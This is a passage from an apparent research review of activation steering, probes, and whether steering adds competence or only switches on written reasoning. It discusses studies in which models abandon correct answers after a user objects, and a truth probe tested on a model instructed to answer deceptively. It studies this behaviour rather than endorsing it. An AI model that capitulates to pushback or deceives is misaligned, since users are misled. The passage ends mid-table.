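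Some evidence suggests that removing a weak signal has no effect. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) examines how eight models respond when a user objects to a correct answer. The models answered trivia questions, then received an objection such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Sometimes a model kept its answer, and sometimes it switched to a wrong one, which the paper calls a flip.

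They averaged the difference in activations between flips and held answers to the same question, to cancel out the question's difficulty. They decided in advance to require an AUROC of at least 0.70 on questions not used to fit the direction. All five models with up to 3 billion parameters fell short, and the three larger ones passed. In three of the models, they then removed the direction from the residual stream at every layer and asked new questions.

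| Model | AUROC | Flips before removal (%) | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Only the direction with the highest AUROC had a clear effect. The direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, predicted flips significantly better than chance but had no clear effect. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality, rather than its statistical significance, predicts whether its direction matters.

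Three models are not enough to establish this. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes a fall as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B, so the two results may not really differ. Llama's result does differ from Qwen2.5-7B's, but the two models come from different families, and Llama got stuck repeating itself in 13 percent of the test conversations, both with and without the direction. Qwen2.5-14B would have been a useful fourth case because its AUROC was 0.720, but the researchers reached their spending limit before running the test.

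The researchers also only removed the direction. If the direction in Qwen2.5-7B drives flips, adding it should cause more of them, but they mention this test without trying it. The direction may also partly represent the wording of the objection, because each pair they compared involved different kinds of objection, such as an appeal to an expert and an expression of disappointment. When they instead compared flips and held answers for one kind of objection at a time, they got directions that broadly agreed with the original, so wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

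A weak signal could explain some of the failures to steer toward success. Kirin's steering directions came from older probes, so they may have been poor estimates. In ChainSearch, the signal was strong only near the end of an attempt, when little of the attempt was left to steer. But the optimized vector did not depend on that signal, so a weak signal does not explain its failure.

Weakness explains the results of Sanyal and colleagues less well. If the groups are balanced and the scores normally distributed, their probes' accuracies of 70 to 75 percent correspond to AUROCs of about 0.77 to 0.83, at least as high as that of the capitulation direction that worked. This comparison is rough because Sanyal and colleagues compared different problems, while Aamir and Bin Adil compared responses to the same question. Weakness also cannot explain the DiffuCoder result, because reversing the push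 caused great damage, and a direction too weak to matter should have been harmless both ways.

### Activations from before and after the behavior

A direction may also fail because it was computed from activations at the wrong point in the text. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering method fixed and varied only the text and tokens from which they took the activations. They steered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters toward mentioning a given thing, adopting a style, refusing requests or writing nonsense. Another model judged whether each response showed the behavior and was still readable.

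Directions taken from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behavior worked in 48 percent of cases on average, compared with 20 percent for directions averaged over finished answers that displayed it. These are the best results over many layers and strengths, so they overstate how well the directions would work with settings chosen in advance. The prompt directions still did better with settings chosen on separate questions.

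In an antonym task, a model given "big" has to work out the opposite just before it answers. Once "small" is in the text, it no longer has to. Across 16 tasks of this type, directions taken from just before the answer worked far better than those taken from text that already contained it.

Finished answers can still contain some of the useful signal, especially for a style the model must maintain from word to word. Ye and colleagues took directions from prompts with finished answers and subtracted their component along a direction taken from just before the behavior. This lowered the success rate from 52 to 31 percent in Gemma, 53 to 33 percent in Qwen, and 23 to 15 percent in Llama.

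This is most relevant to Liu, who fitted most directions at the last token of a finished attempt and then applied them while the model was writing. The one setting that used a direction from the end of the prompt did slightly better than the matching setting with a direction from finished attempts, but the difference could easily be chance.

The timing of the activations doesn't explain Sanyal and colleagues' null result, since they took them from the end of the prompt, as Dutta and colleagues did for COMPASS. Inference-Time Intervention used activations from finished answers and still worked well, so timing isn't decisive for truthfulness either.

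It is also unclear which moment to use for success. There is an identifiable point at which a model is about to refuse or to write "small", but success in a long solution depends on many steps, and the activation just before the first step may contain little information about how to do the rest.

### Pushes that later layers undo

Even a good direction will have no effect if later layers cancel the push. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found signs of such a correction in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took an activation x from ordinary text and rotated it toward another direction u without changing its length:

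x(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here x̂ and u are perpendicular unit vectors, and θ is the angle of rotation. Finlayson and colleagues passed the rotated activations through several layers and measured how quickly the output moved as θ changed. The output moved slowly near ordinary activations, which means the layers drew slightly different activations closer together. A barrier, where a small rotation caused a large change in the output, usually separated two ordinary activations. They call the regions on either side basins, and suggest that steering works by moving an activation across the barrier into another basin.

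They found separate basins for refusing and complying in Llama 3 8B. In a single illustrative case, moving only the first token of a response into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

In a larger test, they pushed activations from English text toward Chinese and counted how often Llama 3.1 8B then chose a Chinese token. On text from a source not used for tuning, an untuned push succeeded 59 percent of the time, and a push with one fixed strength tuned in advance succeeded 75 percent of the time. Choosing the strength separately for each activation, so that the activation landed in the middle of the next basin, raised this to 78 percent. Choosing the best strength for each activation by looking at the output gave 82 percent. The gain from locating the basins was statistically significant but small compared with the gain from tuning a single strength, so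 the result is better evidence that strength matters than that the basins do.

Error correction would explain Sanyal and colleagues' results well. If their push stayed within a basin, the probe at the layer they steered would detect it, later layers would shrink it, and the answers would hardly change. Error correction could also help explain why COMPASS works on Llama-3.1-8B. COMPASS pushes very hard at the last layer, so almost no computation is left to undo the push before the model outputs its next token.

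But correction can't explain the failures in ChainSearch, on Liu's medical questions or in DiffuCoder, because those pushes clearly changed what the models wrote without improving their performance.

Success may not have a basin of its own. A model can recognizably refuse or answer in Chinese whatever the question, but correct solutions to different problems may have little in common besides being correct. Finlayson and colleagues did not examine success directions, but their method could test this idea by rotating activations from failed attempts toward successful ones and looking for a barrier with a second basin beyond it. If a second basin exists, the researchers who got null results should try again with pushes strong enough to reach it. Otherwise, pushing harder along the same direction would be unlikely to help.

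## Whether steering adds competence or changes how the model works

The gains from COMPASS on grade-school mathematics are too large to be chance, so steering can make a model do better. It is less clear whether steering enables the model to solve problems that were beyond it or gets it to use an ability it already had.

The answer affects how to interpret a success direction. If steering adds competence, the model presumably uses the direction to solve problems. If steering only switches the model from stating an answer to working one out, the direction may represent that switch, and would then predict success only because worked-out answers are more often right.

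### A test for added competence

A model that fails a problem once may still be able to solve it on another attempt or with another prompt. If p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 2 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has an 87 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Steering that raised the chance per attempt to 60 percent would be very useful, but it would not have given the model an ability it lacked.

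To show that steering adds competence, researchers would need to find problems that the steered model solves and the unsteered model fails under every reasonable prompt and in many samples. No number of failures proves that the unsteered model can't solve a problem. After 100 failures in a row, its success rate could still be as high as 3 percent (the upper 95 percent limit), and after 256 it could be about 1 percent. Whether steering adds competence is therefore partly a matter of degree, and researchers would need to set the same number of attempts for both versions of the model in advance. They should also avoid multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses will eventually pick the right option.

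A weaker but easier test compares the steered model with the unsteered model given the best available prompt. If steering only changes how the model works, the steered model should do about as well as the unsteered model with a prompt that asks it to show its working, and no better.

### What COMPASS changes

COMPASS mostly fits this prediction. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering roughly matched chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K and beat it by 0.7 points, or two problems, on SVAMP. It fell short of prompting by 1.8 points on MATH-500 and by 4.4 points on the competition problems in HARP.

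Dutta and colleagues describe the effect as eliciting reasoning. They argue that the steered model does not imitate a chain of thought, because it writes a short derivation and stops, using 20 to 70 percent fewer tokens. But some of the extra length of the chain-of-thought answers comes from their prompts. For problems with three or more steps, the chain-of-thought prompt for Llama requires numbered headings, a description of each step and a fixed closing sentence. It would be fairer to compare the steered model with one prompted to write two lines of working.

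The success direction may separate problems on which the model was about to work out an answer from problems on which it was about to state one directly. Llama-3.1-8B's unsteered answers on GSM8K average 93 tokens, far more than a bare number needs, so the model evidently wrote out some working despite the direct-answer prompt. Correct answers also tended to begin with "To", as in "To find the total". Researchers could test this explanation by fitting the direction only to answers that begin in the same way. If the gain from steering then disappeared, the difference in working would probably explain it.

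This would also help to explain some of the null results. In Liu's medical attempts and the ChainSearch attempts, the model writes out its working whether it succeeds or fails, so a direction fitted to those attempts can't capture a switch to writing out the working.

The location of the push fits the same explanation. COMPASS steers Llama-3.1-8B only in the last layer, so the push can affect the rest of the answer only through the words it leads the model to write. For example, an answer that starts with "To find the total" is likely to continue with a calculation, whereas one that starts with "15 kg." is already complete.

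Three simple controls would test this explanation:

- Begin the unsteered model's answer with "To" and let the model continue.
- Add a constant to the logit of "To" at the first token, with no other push.
- Apply the push to a model whose prompt already asks for a chain of thought.

If steering only gets the model to start writing out its working, then making it begin with "To", or making that word more likely, should reproduce most of the gain. Steering a model that already writes out its working should add little. Dutta and colleagues report none of these controls, but other researchers have run very similar tests on other kinds of steering.

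### Forcing the opening word

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, studied vectors they trained to improve performance. They added a vector to the residual stream after one layer and trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. They kept the model's own parameters fixed.

Sinii and colleagues averaged accuracy over six sets of mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 14.3 percent without steering and 29.4 percent with a vector added after its last layer. Training all the model's parameters raised accuracy to 43.8 percent. The last-layer vector mainly raised the probability that the answer would begin with "To". When the researchers put "To" at the end of each prompt instead of using the vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

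The last-layer vector helped Llama-3.1-8B less, and the word it made more likely was "Step". Adding "Step" to the end of each prompt also helped, and it worked better than the vector with greedy decoding, where the model always chooses its most probable token. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector cannot act on the first token alone, so it also disturbs later ones.

These results make it plausible that the opening word explains much of the COMPASS gain in Llama, where steering is also applied at the last layer. They do not prove it, because COMPASS derives its vectors by a different procedure and "To" had its large effect in a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

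Steering also has effects beyond the opening word. A vector added after a middle layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B brought accuracy to 40.0 percent, far above what opening with "To" achieved alone. A vector added after the second-to-last layer also favored "To", but it made the model more likely to write "calculations" instead of "solution", and to start a new line or a comment in Python code. These changes affect how the model sets out its work after the first word.

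Part of the gain in this study comes from a weak baseline, because the unsteered models sampled each token at random according to its probability. When unsteered Llama-3.1-8B instead always chose the most probable token (greedy decoding), its score rose from 11.7 to 21.5 percent. That is two thirds of the way to the 26.4 percent it reached when Sinii and colleagues trained all its parameters.

Steering vectors trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94 percent of the gain it got from its own vectors. This suggests that the vectors rely on something the two versions share, although other transfers between models were much weaker and one lowered accuracy.

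### Starting a chain of thought with one feature

In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to steer models already prompted to reason. To choose the features, they gave each model 1,000 GSM8K training questions, once with a direct-answer prompt and once with a chain-of-thought prompt. The candidates were the features that differed most between the two prompts at the first step of the answer. They then raised the candidates one at a time and selected from those that consistently helped.

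The intervention changes the activation h to

h′ = h + D(z′) − D(z)

Here z is the list of features, z′ is the same list with the chosen feature raised, and D is the autoencoder's conversion from features back to an activation. The conversion is imperfect, so subtracting D(z) keeps its errors out of the model. He and colleagues steered one layer at the first step of the answer, and the model wrote the rest without further steering.

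The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved, with the average number of tokens in parentheses.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, steered | Chain of thought | Chain of thought, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 (17) | 73.3 (83) | 79.3 (234) | 84.1 (227) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7 (12) | 88.8 (53) | 96.1 (268) | 96.5 (257) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9 (14) | 60.6 (357) | 59.7 (400) | 59.6 (393) |
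| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 (32) | 60.0 (141) | 61.1 (421) | 62.5 (422) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4 (6) | 74.0 (243) | 78.1 (193) | 82.8 (232) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2 (5) | 70.9 (101) | 92.7 (181) | 92.8 (168) |

Steering raised the accuracy of direct answers by 26 to 66 points. When the models were already writing a chain of thought, steering changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points in four of the six models. He et al. conclude that steering triggers reasoning but does little to improve reasoning already under way.

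The gains of nearly 5 points in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B are harder to dismiss, but at least in Llama, a better prompt would have done as much. Steering raised Llama's score to 84.1 percent, which is less than the same model scored without steering in tests by Li, Guruprasad and colleagues. On a set of puzzles about the order of three objects, Gemma-3-4B scored 59.6 percent with direct answers and only 50.0 percent with a chain of thought. When He and colleagues steered the chain of thought, its score rose by about 31 points to 80.8 percent. The chain-of-thought prompt clearly suited this model badly, so its low score without steering is weak evidence of what the model could do with a different prompt.

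The chain-of-thought scores for the Qwen models are probably too low. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-4B's chains of thought averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of only 12, which suggests that a limit of about 512 tokens cut off most of them. The model scored 18.8 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. On GSM8K, it scored 61.1 percent here but 92.3 percent when Dutta and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens. With a higher limit, the unsteered Qwen3-4B would probably do far better than the steered one did. The limit also casts doubt on the claim by He and colleagues that GPQA depends little on written reasoning.

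Three studies have now steered Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K from very different starting points.

| Study | Unsteered (%) | Steered (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 24.5 | 73.3 | 48.8 |
| Dutta and colleagues | 66.8 | 83.7 | 16.9 |
| Li, Guruprasad and colleagues | 86.0 | 86.7 | 0.7 |

The comparison is rough because the steering methods differ. But the unsteered scores span 61 points and the steered ones only 13, and the gain shrinks as the unsteered score rises. If steering added competence, the model that started at 86.0 percent should also have gained noticeably, since it still failed about 185 of the 1,319 problems.

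He and colleagues also tested what activates their feature. Prompts such as "Solve carefully" activated it at least as strongly as the usual step-by-step prompt but did not give higher accuracy. Another prompt told Llama-3.1-8B to restate the problem using "First" and "Next" without calculating anything. This prompt activated the feature less than a direct-answer prompt did, so the feature does not simply respond to the vocabulary of step-by-step answers. He and colleagues interpret the feature as a signal that the model is in a reasoning mode, not as a direct predictor of a correct answer.

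Suppressing features can remove the benefit of a chain of thought. When He and colleagues suppressed the top 25 features in Qwen3-4B, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1 to 12.1 percent, although its average answer grew from 421 to 479 tokens. They take this as evidence that long answers are not enough without the features. However, an apparent limit on answer length probably cut off more of these longer answers than before. Suppressing unrelated features by the same amount would show how much of the fall comes from general damage to the model.

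The choice of vector matters even when the aim is only to switch modes. For comparison, He and colleagues steered along the average difference between activations under the two prompts. This brought Llama-3.1-8B to 68.4 percent on GSM8K but had no effect on Qwen3-4B. Steering can therefore have no effect even when the model has a better way of working available.

### Steering away from repeated checking

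A direct-answer prompt leaves a model writing too little, but models trained to reason at length can write too much. In *SEAL*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) steered such models toward writing less. They split each model's reasoning at blank lines and sorted the pieces by keywords. A piece that begins with "Wait" or contains a phrase such as "let me check" counts as reflection. One that begins with "Alternatively" or mentions another approach counts as a transition, and everything else counts as execution. At the same level of difficulty, failed attempts contained more pieces of all three kinds than successful ones.

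Their vector is the average activation for execution minus the average for reflection and transitions, with activations taken at blank lines. They added the vector at each blank line as the model worked. As a control, they lowered the logits of words such as "wait" and "alternatively" without steering. This is close to the logit control that COMPASS lacks.

They tested two models that DeepSeek trained to reason, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with both greedy decoding and sampling. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

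| Model | Benchmark | Decoding | Unsteered | Lower logits | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | MATH-500 | Greedy | 67.0 | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| 1.5B | MATH-500 | Sampling | 79.9 | 80.3 | 81.6 |
| 1.5B | LiveCodeBench | Greedy | 18.5 | 25.8 | 28.5 |
| 1.5B | LiveCodeBench | Sampling | 29.6 | 28.2 | 32.2 |
| 7B | MATH-500 | Greedy | 85.8 | 87.4 | 89.4 |
| 7B | MATH-500 | Sampling | 89.7 | 90.3 | 91.3 |
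| 7B | LiveCodeBench | Greedy | 44.5 | 46.3 | 51.7 |
| 7B | LiveCodeBench | Sampling | 49.7 | 53.8 | 56.3 |

The headline gain of 11 points, for the smaller model on MATH-500, comes mostly from correcting a weakness of greedy decoding. Sampling without steering scored 79.9 percent, higher than the 78.0 percent from steering with greedy decoding, and adding steering to sampling raised the score by only 1.7 points. Greedy decoding can trap a model in a loop, and Chen and colleagues note that steering helps the model avoid endless rechecking.

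Lowering the logits of a few words accounted for 9.6 of those 11 points, but it did worse than steering in every row of the table. Chen and colleagues found that the model's output then still contained second thoughts, phrased in other words. They argue that steering suppresses the behavior itself and not just particular words.

The gains on code are more convincing. With sampling, steering added 6.6 points for the 7B model, compared with 4.1 from the lower logits. It also added 6.6 points for QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, on a benchmark of 400 problems. These models were already reasoning, so steering did more than start a chain of thought. But the vector came from mathematics problems, and it worked better on code than vectors that Chen and colleagues fitted to code (51.7 percent against 49.0 for the 7B model with greedy decoding). A vector fitted to mathematics is unlikely to supply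 programming knowledge, and more likely changes a habit that wastes effort in both subjects.

Pushing further against reflection did not always help, so some checking seems to be useful. Weakening execution cut the 7B model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.8 to 65.0 percent. Steering that makes a reasoning model write more can also help a little. *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports gains of 3.34 and 4.80 percent on two benchmarks for a Llama model trained by DeepSeek, along with longer answers. The evidence about length is weak because the comparison covers the questions whose answers were in the shortest quarter before steering, and any random change to the answers would tend to lengthen those. Still, if some models can benefit from more written reasoning and others from less, steering helps by changing how the model works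 rather than by raising a single quantity of competence.

Sinii and colleagues cite work by Venhoff and colleagues (2025) that uses contrasting examples to extract a direction for backtracking (abandoning a step and trying again). Venhoff and colleagues make the case for elicitation in the title of another 2025 paper, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*.

### Gains without longer answers

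A few results are harder to explain by a switch to written working. Some come from Fractional Reasoning, a method by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fractional Reasoning via Latent Steering Vectors Improves Inference Time Compute*. It pushes along the main direction v that separates activations under a step-by-step prompt from those under a direct-answer prompt, then restores each activation's original length:

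h′ = (h + αv) × ‖h‖ / ‖h + αv‖

Steering can raise accuracy with little or no increase in answer length, even though the direction comes from requests for more or less working. When Dutta and colleagues applied the method to Gemma4-12B on GSM8K, accuracy rose by 16 points while the average answer shrank from 67 to 55 tokens. On SVAMP, accuracy rose by about 11 points and the average answer grew only from 3 tokens to 7. On MATH-500, COMPASS added 11.4 points for Gemma4-12B while the average answer grew from 347 to 366 tokens.

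Average answer lengths can hide a switch to writing out the working on a minority of problems. On SVAMP, steering added an average of four tokens per answer, or 1,200 tokens over 300 problems. The net gain was about 33 problems, so if all the extra tokens went into those, each got about 36, enough for a one-step calculation. On GSM8K, a few runaway answers could have inflated the unsteered average, since 1 percent of answers running to the 2,048-token limit would add about 20 tokens to it. The lengths of individual answers would show whether steering caused such a switch. If steering corrected answers that still contained no working, the model would be calculating better before it wrote anything. That would be new competence at answering directly, but not at solving the problems, since Gemma4-12B solves 96.1 percent of GSM8K and 94.3 percent of SVAMP with a chain of thought.

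In one example from Højer and colleagues, Mistral-7B wrote out its working both with and without steering. The task was to find the total number of bolts in a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half as much white fiber. Without steering, the model numbered its steps, treated "half that much" as half a bolt, and answered 2.5. With steering, it wrote nearly the same steps but added that half as much "is 1 bolt of white fiber", and correctly answered 3.

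In this example, the push changed the steps the model wrote, not just whether it wrote any. But one corrected answer is weak evidence of added competence. Mistral-7B might well have got 3 on another attempt, and the example comes from the best-performing of many strengths between −3 and 3. Højer and colleagues describe the accuracy curve on GSM8K as jagged, which would happen if many pushes corrected a few answers and made a few others wrong. With a negative α, the push may not have been toward success.

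### Steering across many samples

Liu and colleagues come closest to the many-sample test. For each question, they generated answers at 20 steering strengths, then chose a final answer by majority vote or by taking the one a separate model scored highest. They compared this with the same number of answers from the unsteered model. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model | Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPQA |
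|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Majority vote | 39.2 | 86.9 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Majority vote, steered | 42.6 | 89.5 | 37.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Best-scoring answer | 36.6 | 79.1 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Best-scoring answer, steered | 41.2 | 90.3 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Majority vote | 78.6 | 87.9 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Majority vote, steered | 81.4 | 93.1 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Best-scoring answer | 77.2 | 91.2 | 34.3 |
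| Qwen2.5-7B | Best-scoring answer, steered | 80.4 | 95.2 | 41.9 |

Steering helped in all twelve comparisons, by 2.6 to 11.2 points. These gains persist under repeated sampling, whereas SEAL's gain on MATH-500 mostly disappeared even with a single sample, so they might look like added competence.

A vote does not show which problems a model can solve, though. Suppose 30 percent of unsteered samples give the right answer and 40 percent give a particular wrong answer. If steering changes these shares to 45 and 35 percent, the vote switches from wrong to right, even though the unsteered model could already solve the problem. Picking the best-scoring answer has a similar weakness, because it depends on the scorer. For unsteered Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the best-scoring answers were right 79.1 percent of the time, while a simple vote reached 86.9 percent, so the scorer must often have ranked a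 wrong answer above a correct one.

The steered samples were also more varied, because they used many strengths of an instruction to reason, while the unsteered ones all came from one standard prompt. Liu and colleagues credit the gains to this variety, which they say covers more of the possible solutions. Unsteered samples from differently worded prompts might have the same advantage.

None of these studies shows that steering adds competence in the strict sense. Researchers could test this simply with samples like those of Liu and colleagues. They could count the problems that at least one steered answer got right and no unsteered answer did, then compare that with the number for which the reverse was true.

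## What each kind of intervention shows that a probe cannot

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to change the model's activations and see whether its answers change. They can add the probe's direction, compare its effect with that of random directions, reverse it, erase it, or swap the activations' component along it between a successful attempt and a failed one.

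Cho and colleagues ran almost all of these tests on directions that separate true from false answers to TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions. The tests work the same way for task success.

### What the probes establish

Cho and colleagues trained probes on 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The probes' AUROC on new questions ranged from 0.80 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B. A simpler classifier did about as well. It reduces the activations to eight dimensions chosen for their relation to the labels, averages the correct and incorrect answers separately, and checks which average a new answer is closer to.

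Answer length predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.54, so the probes did not depend on length. For Qwen2-7B, confidence does not explain the result either. When the researchers asked this model whether an answer was correct, the probability it gave to "Yes" had an AUROC of 0.48, compared with 0.93 for the simple classifier. A probe that used only this stated confidence could not have reached 0.93, even by treating low confidence as a sign of correctness. On three ordinary question sets, the two methods performed about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 for the model's own judgment and 0.91 to 0.97 for the classifier.

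The probes did not find a general direction for truth. Those trained on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets. Training on several sets at once raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models, but only to between 0.50 and 0.56 for the GPT-2 models. On HaluEval, which pairs each question with a passage and an answer, probes trained on TruthfulQA scored as low as 0.18, so they usually ranked wrong answers above right ones. Probes trained on HaluEval scored at least 0.98.

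The high AUROCs also depend on testing the classifiers on answers that the researchers supplied. On multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, the classifier for Qwen2-7B had an AUROC of 0.96 on supplied answers and 0.69 on answers the model generated itself.

### Adding the direction

For the steering experiment, Cho and colleagues fitted a direction on 200 TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 617. They added the direction to the residual stream at every token, in the layer where the probe worked best, with a strength α between −5 and 5. One unit of α is 5 percent of the length of a typical activation, so the strongest pushes were about a quarter of that length.

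Without steering, Qwen2-7B answered 56 percent of the questions wrongly. The error rate rose to 61 percent at an α of −5 and fell to 52 percent at an α of 5, a difference of 9.1 points before rounding. If the result is not due to chance, later layers must respond to steering in a way that affects the answers, which a probe could not have shown.

The 9.1-point difference is between two steered versions of the model. Steering toward truth reduced error by only about 4 points relative to the unsteered model. The standard error of that reduction, or the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is about 2.8 points if we treat the two runs as separate samples. The reduction is therefore 1.4 standard errors, and anything below about two could easily be due to chance.

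The grading is also a weakness. Cho and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared more words with TruthfulQA's correct answers than with its incorrect ones. Suppose the correct answer is "The seeds pass through you" and the incorrect one is "Watermelons grow in your stomach". A model that replies "It's a myth that watermelons grow in your stomach" is right, but this method would mark it wrong.

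Cho and colleagues graded the steered answers by word overlap, although they had reason to distrust this method. In a separate experiment with 300 generated answers, it often disagreed with grading by a language model, and they decided not to report how well the probe detects errors in free-form answers. Random grading errors would only make an effect of steering harder to see, but a systematic error could create a false one. Such an error is possible here because the direction came from TruthfulQA's own answers and may have pushed the model toward their wording.

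### Random and orthogonal directions

Cho and colleagues compared the learned direction with two controls. One was a random vector, and the other was the same random vector with its component along the learned direction removed, which makes it orthogonal (at right angles) to that direction. The table gives the results for all six models they steered. The last three columns show how many points the error rate fell from an α of −5 to an α of 5, so a negative number means it rose.

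| Model | Errors, unsteered (%) | Learned direction | Random | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 56 | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 72 | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65 | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59 | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57 | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The paper's abstract reports a shift of 9.1 points "on six models", but only the two Qwen2 models shifted by that amount. The standard errors are 2.6 to 2.8 points. The effect is more than three standard errors in Qwen2-7B, Qwen2-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. It is 1.9 standard errors in Llama-3.2-3B, 1.6 in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.0 in Gemma. All six effects have the expected sign, so chance is a less likely explanation for the whole set than for the weaker results alone.

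In Gemma, both controls changed the error rate by more than the learned direction did, so the size of the effect provides no evidence that the learned direction is special. Cho and colleagues instead report a specificity of 7.3 points, which they calculate by subtracting the orthogonal effect from the learned one. Comparing sizes is fairer because the sign of a random vector is arbitrary. With the opposite vector, the orthogonal effect would have been +4.5 instead of −4.5, and Gemma's specificity would have been −1.7.

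The orthogonal control adds almost nothing to the random one. Qwen2-7B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about 0.02. Removing such a small component barely changes the vector, so each model was in effect tested twice with the same control direction. Several independent random vectors would have been more informative.

Random directions control for the size of the change to the activations, but not for other properties that might make it effective. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random vector mostly points along directions in which they vary little. A stricter control would use a direction with natural variation but no relation to truth, such as the difference between the average activations for history questions and health questions. If steering along that direction had no effect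 and steering along the learned direction did, it would be much harder to argue that the model responds to any meaningful change.

### Reversing the sign

If steering affects a model only by damaging it, steering in the opposite direction should do damage too. In Qwen2-7B, the error rate instead fell steadily as α went from −5 to 5, so damage can't be the whole explanation. COMPASS passed a similar test on mathematics, with much larger effects. But in ChainSearch, Nwadike and colleagues found no consistent difference between positive and negative steering. DiffuCoder did much worse when steered toward failure but no better when steered toward success.

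A sign-dependent effect can still come from something other than truth or competence. Many of TruthfulQA's questions invite a false belief, and the right response is often to deny it. A vector that made the model more likely to deny claims would lower the error rate on these questions, and its reverse would raise it, even if the model got no better at telling true from false. Researchers could check this by steering on questions whose true answers are affirmative, where a vector that only encouraged denial should cause more errors.

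### Erasure

Erasure is a better test than steering of whether the model uses a direction on its own, because erasure removes part of the model's ordinary computation instead of adding to it.

Cho and colleagues erased the truth direction with RLACE, which alternates between training a classifier to predict the label from the activations and adjusting a projection to make the classifier fail. In all five models they tested, the AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51. For Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

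They conclude that the direction is necessary, and specify in the body of the paper that they mean necessary for detection. The result shows that RLACE made the label unreadable to linear classifiers, as it is designed to do. It does not show that the model needs the direction to answer questions, because they never graded the model's answers with the direction erased. Liu did measure answers to medical questions after an erasure, but with a weak control.

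A second method, INLP, trains a probe, removes the direction of the probe's weights from the activations, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats. After 32 rounds, the AUROC for Qwen2-7B was still 0.75, whereas RLACE had brought it to chance. These results are compatible because a probe's weights may point well away from the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers, so removing them can leave much of that difference in place. The number of directions researchers have to erase therefore depends on both the method and the model.

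### Erasing parts of a direction

A direction may combine features that the model uses with others that are useful only to the probe. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B. The model was told to answer deceptively when labeling factual statements "True" or "False".

They used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to write each activation h as an approximate sum. Each feature has a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ that changes from one input to the next. The probe's score then splits into one term per feature:

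w·h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features in two ways. One ranking uses the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature's direction matches the probe's. The other uses the gradient of logit(True) − logit(False) with respect to fᵢ, which estimates how much a small change in the feature would affect the answer. Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both rankings, though that is much more than the two or three expected by chance.

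They then ablated groups of features, which means subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activation for each feature in the group, and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 16 features high in both rankings flipped 13 percent of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing features high only in the probe's ranking flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. The gap was smaller when they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing 28 features of each kind flipped 12.2 percent of answers for features high in both rankings, 8.5 percent for those high only in the probe's, and 1.0 percent for random ones.

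The next table compares groups of 16 features with removal of the probe's whole direction. The last column gives the relative change in the probe's score.

| What they removed | Answers flipped (%) | Change in probe's score |
|---|---|---|
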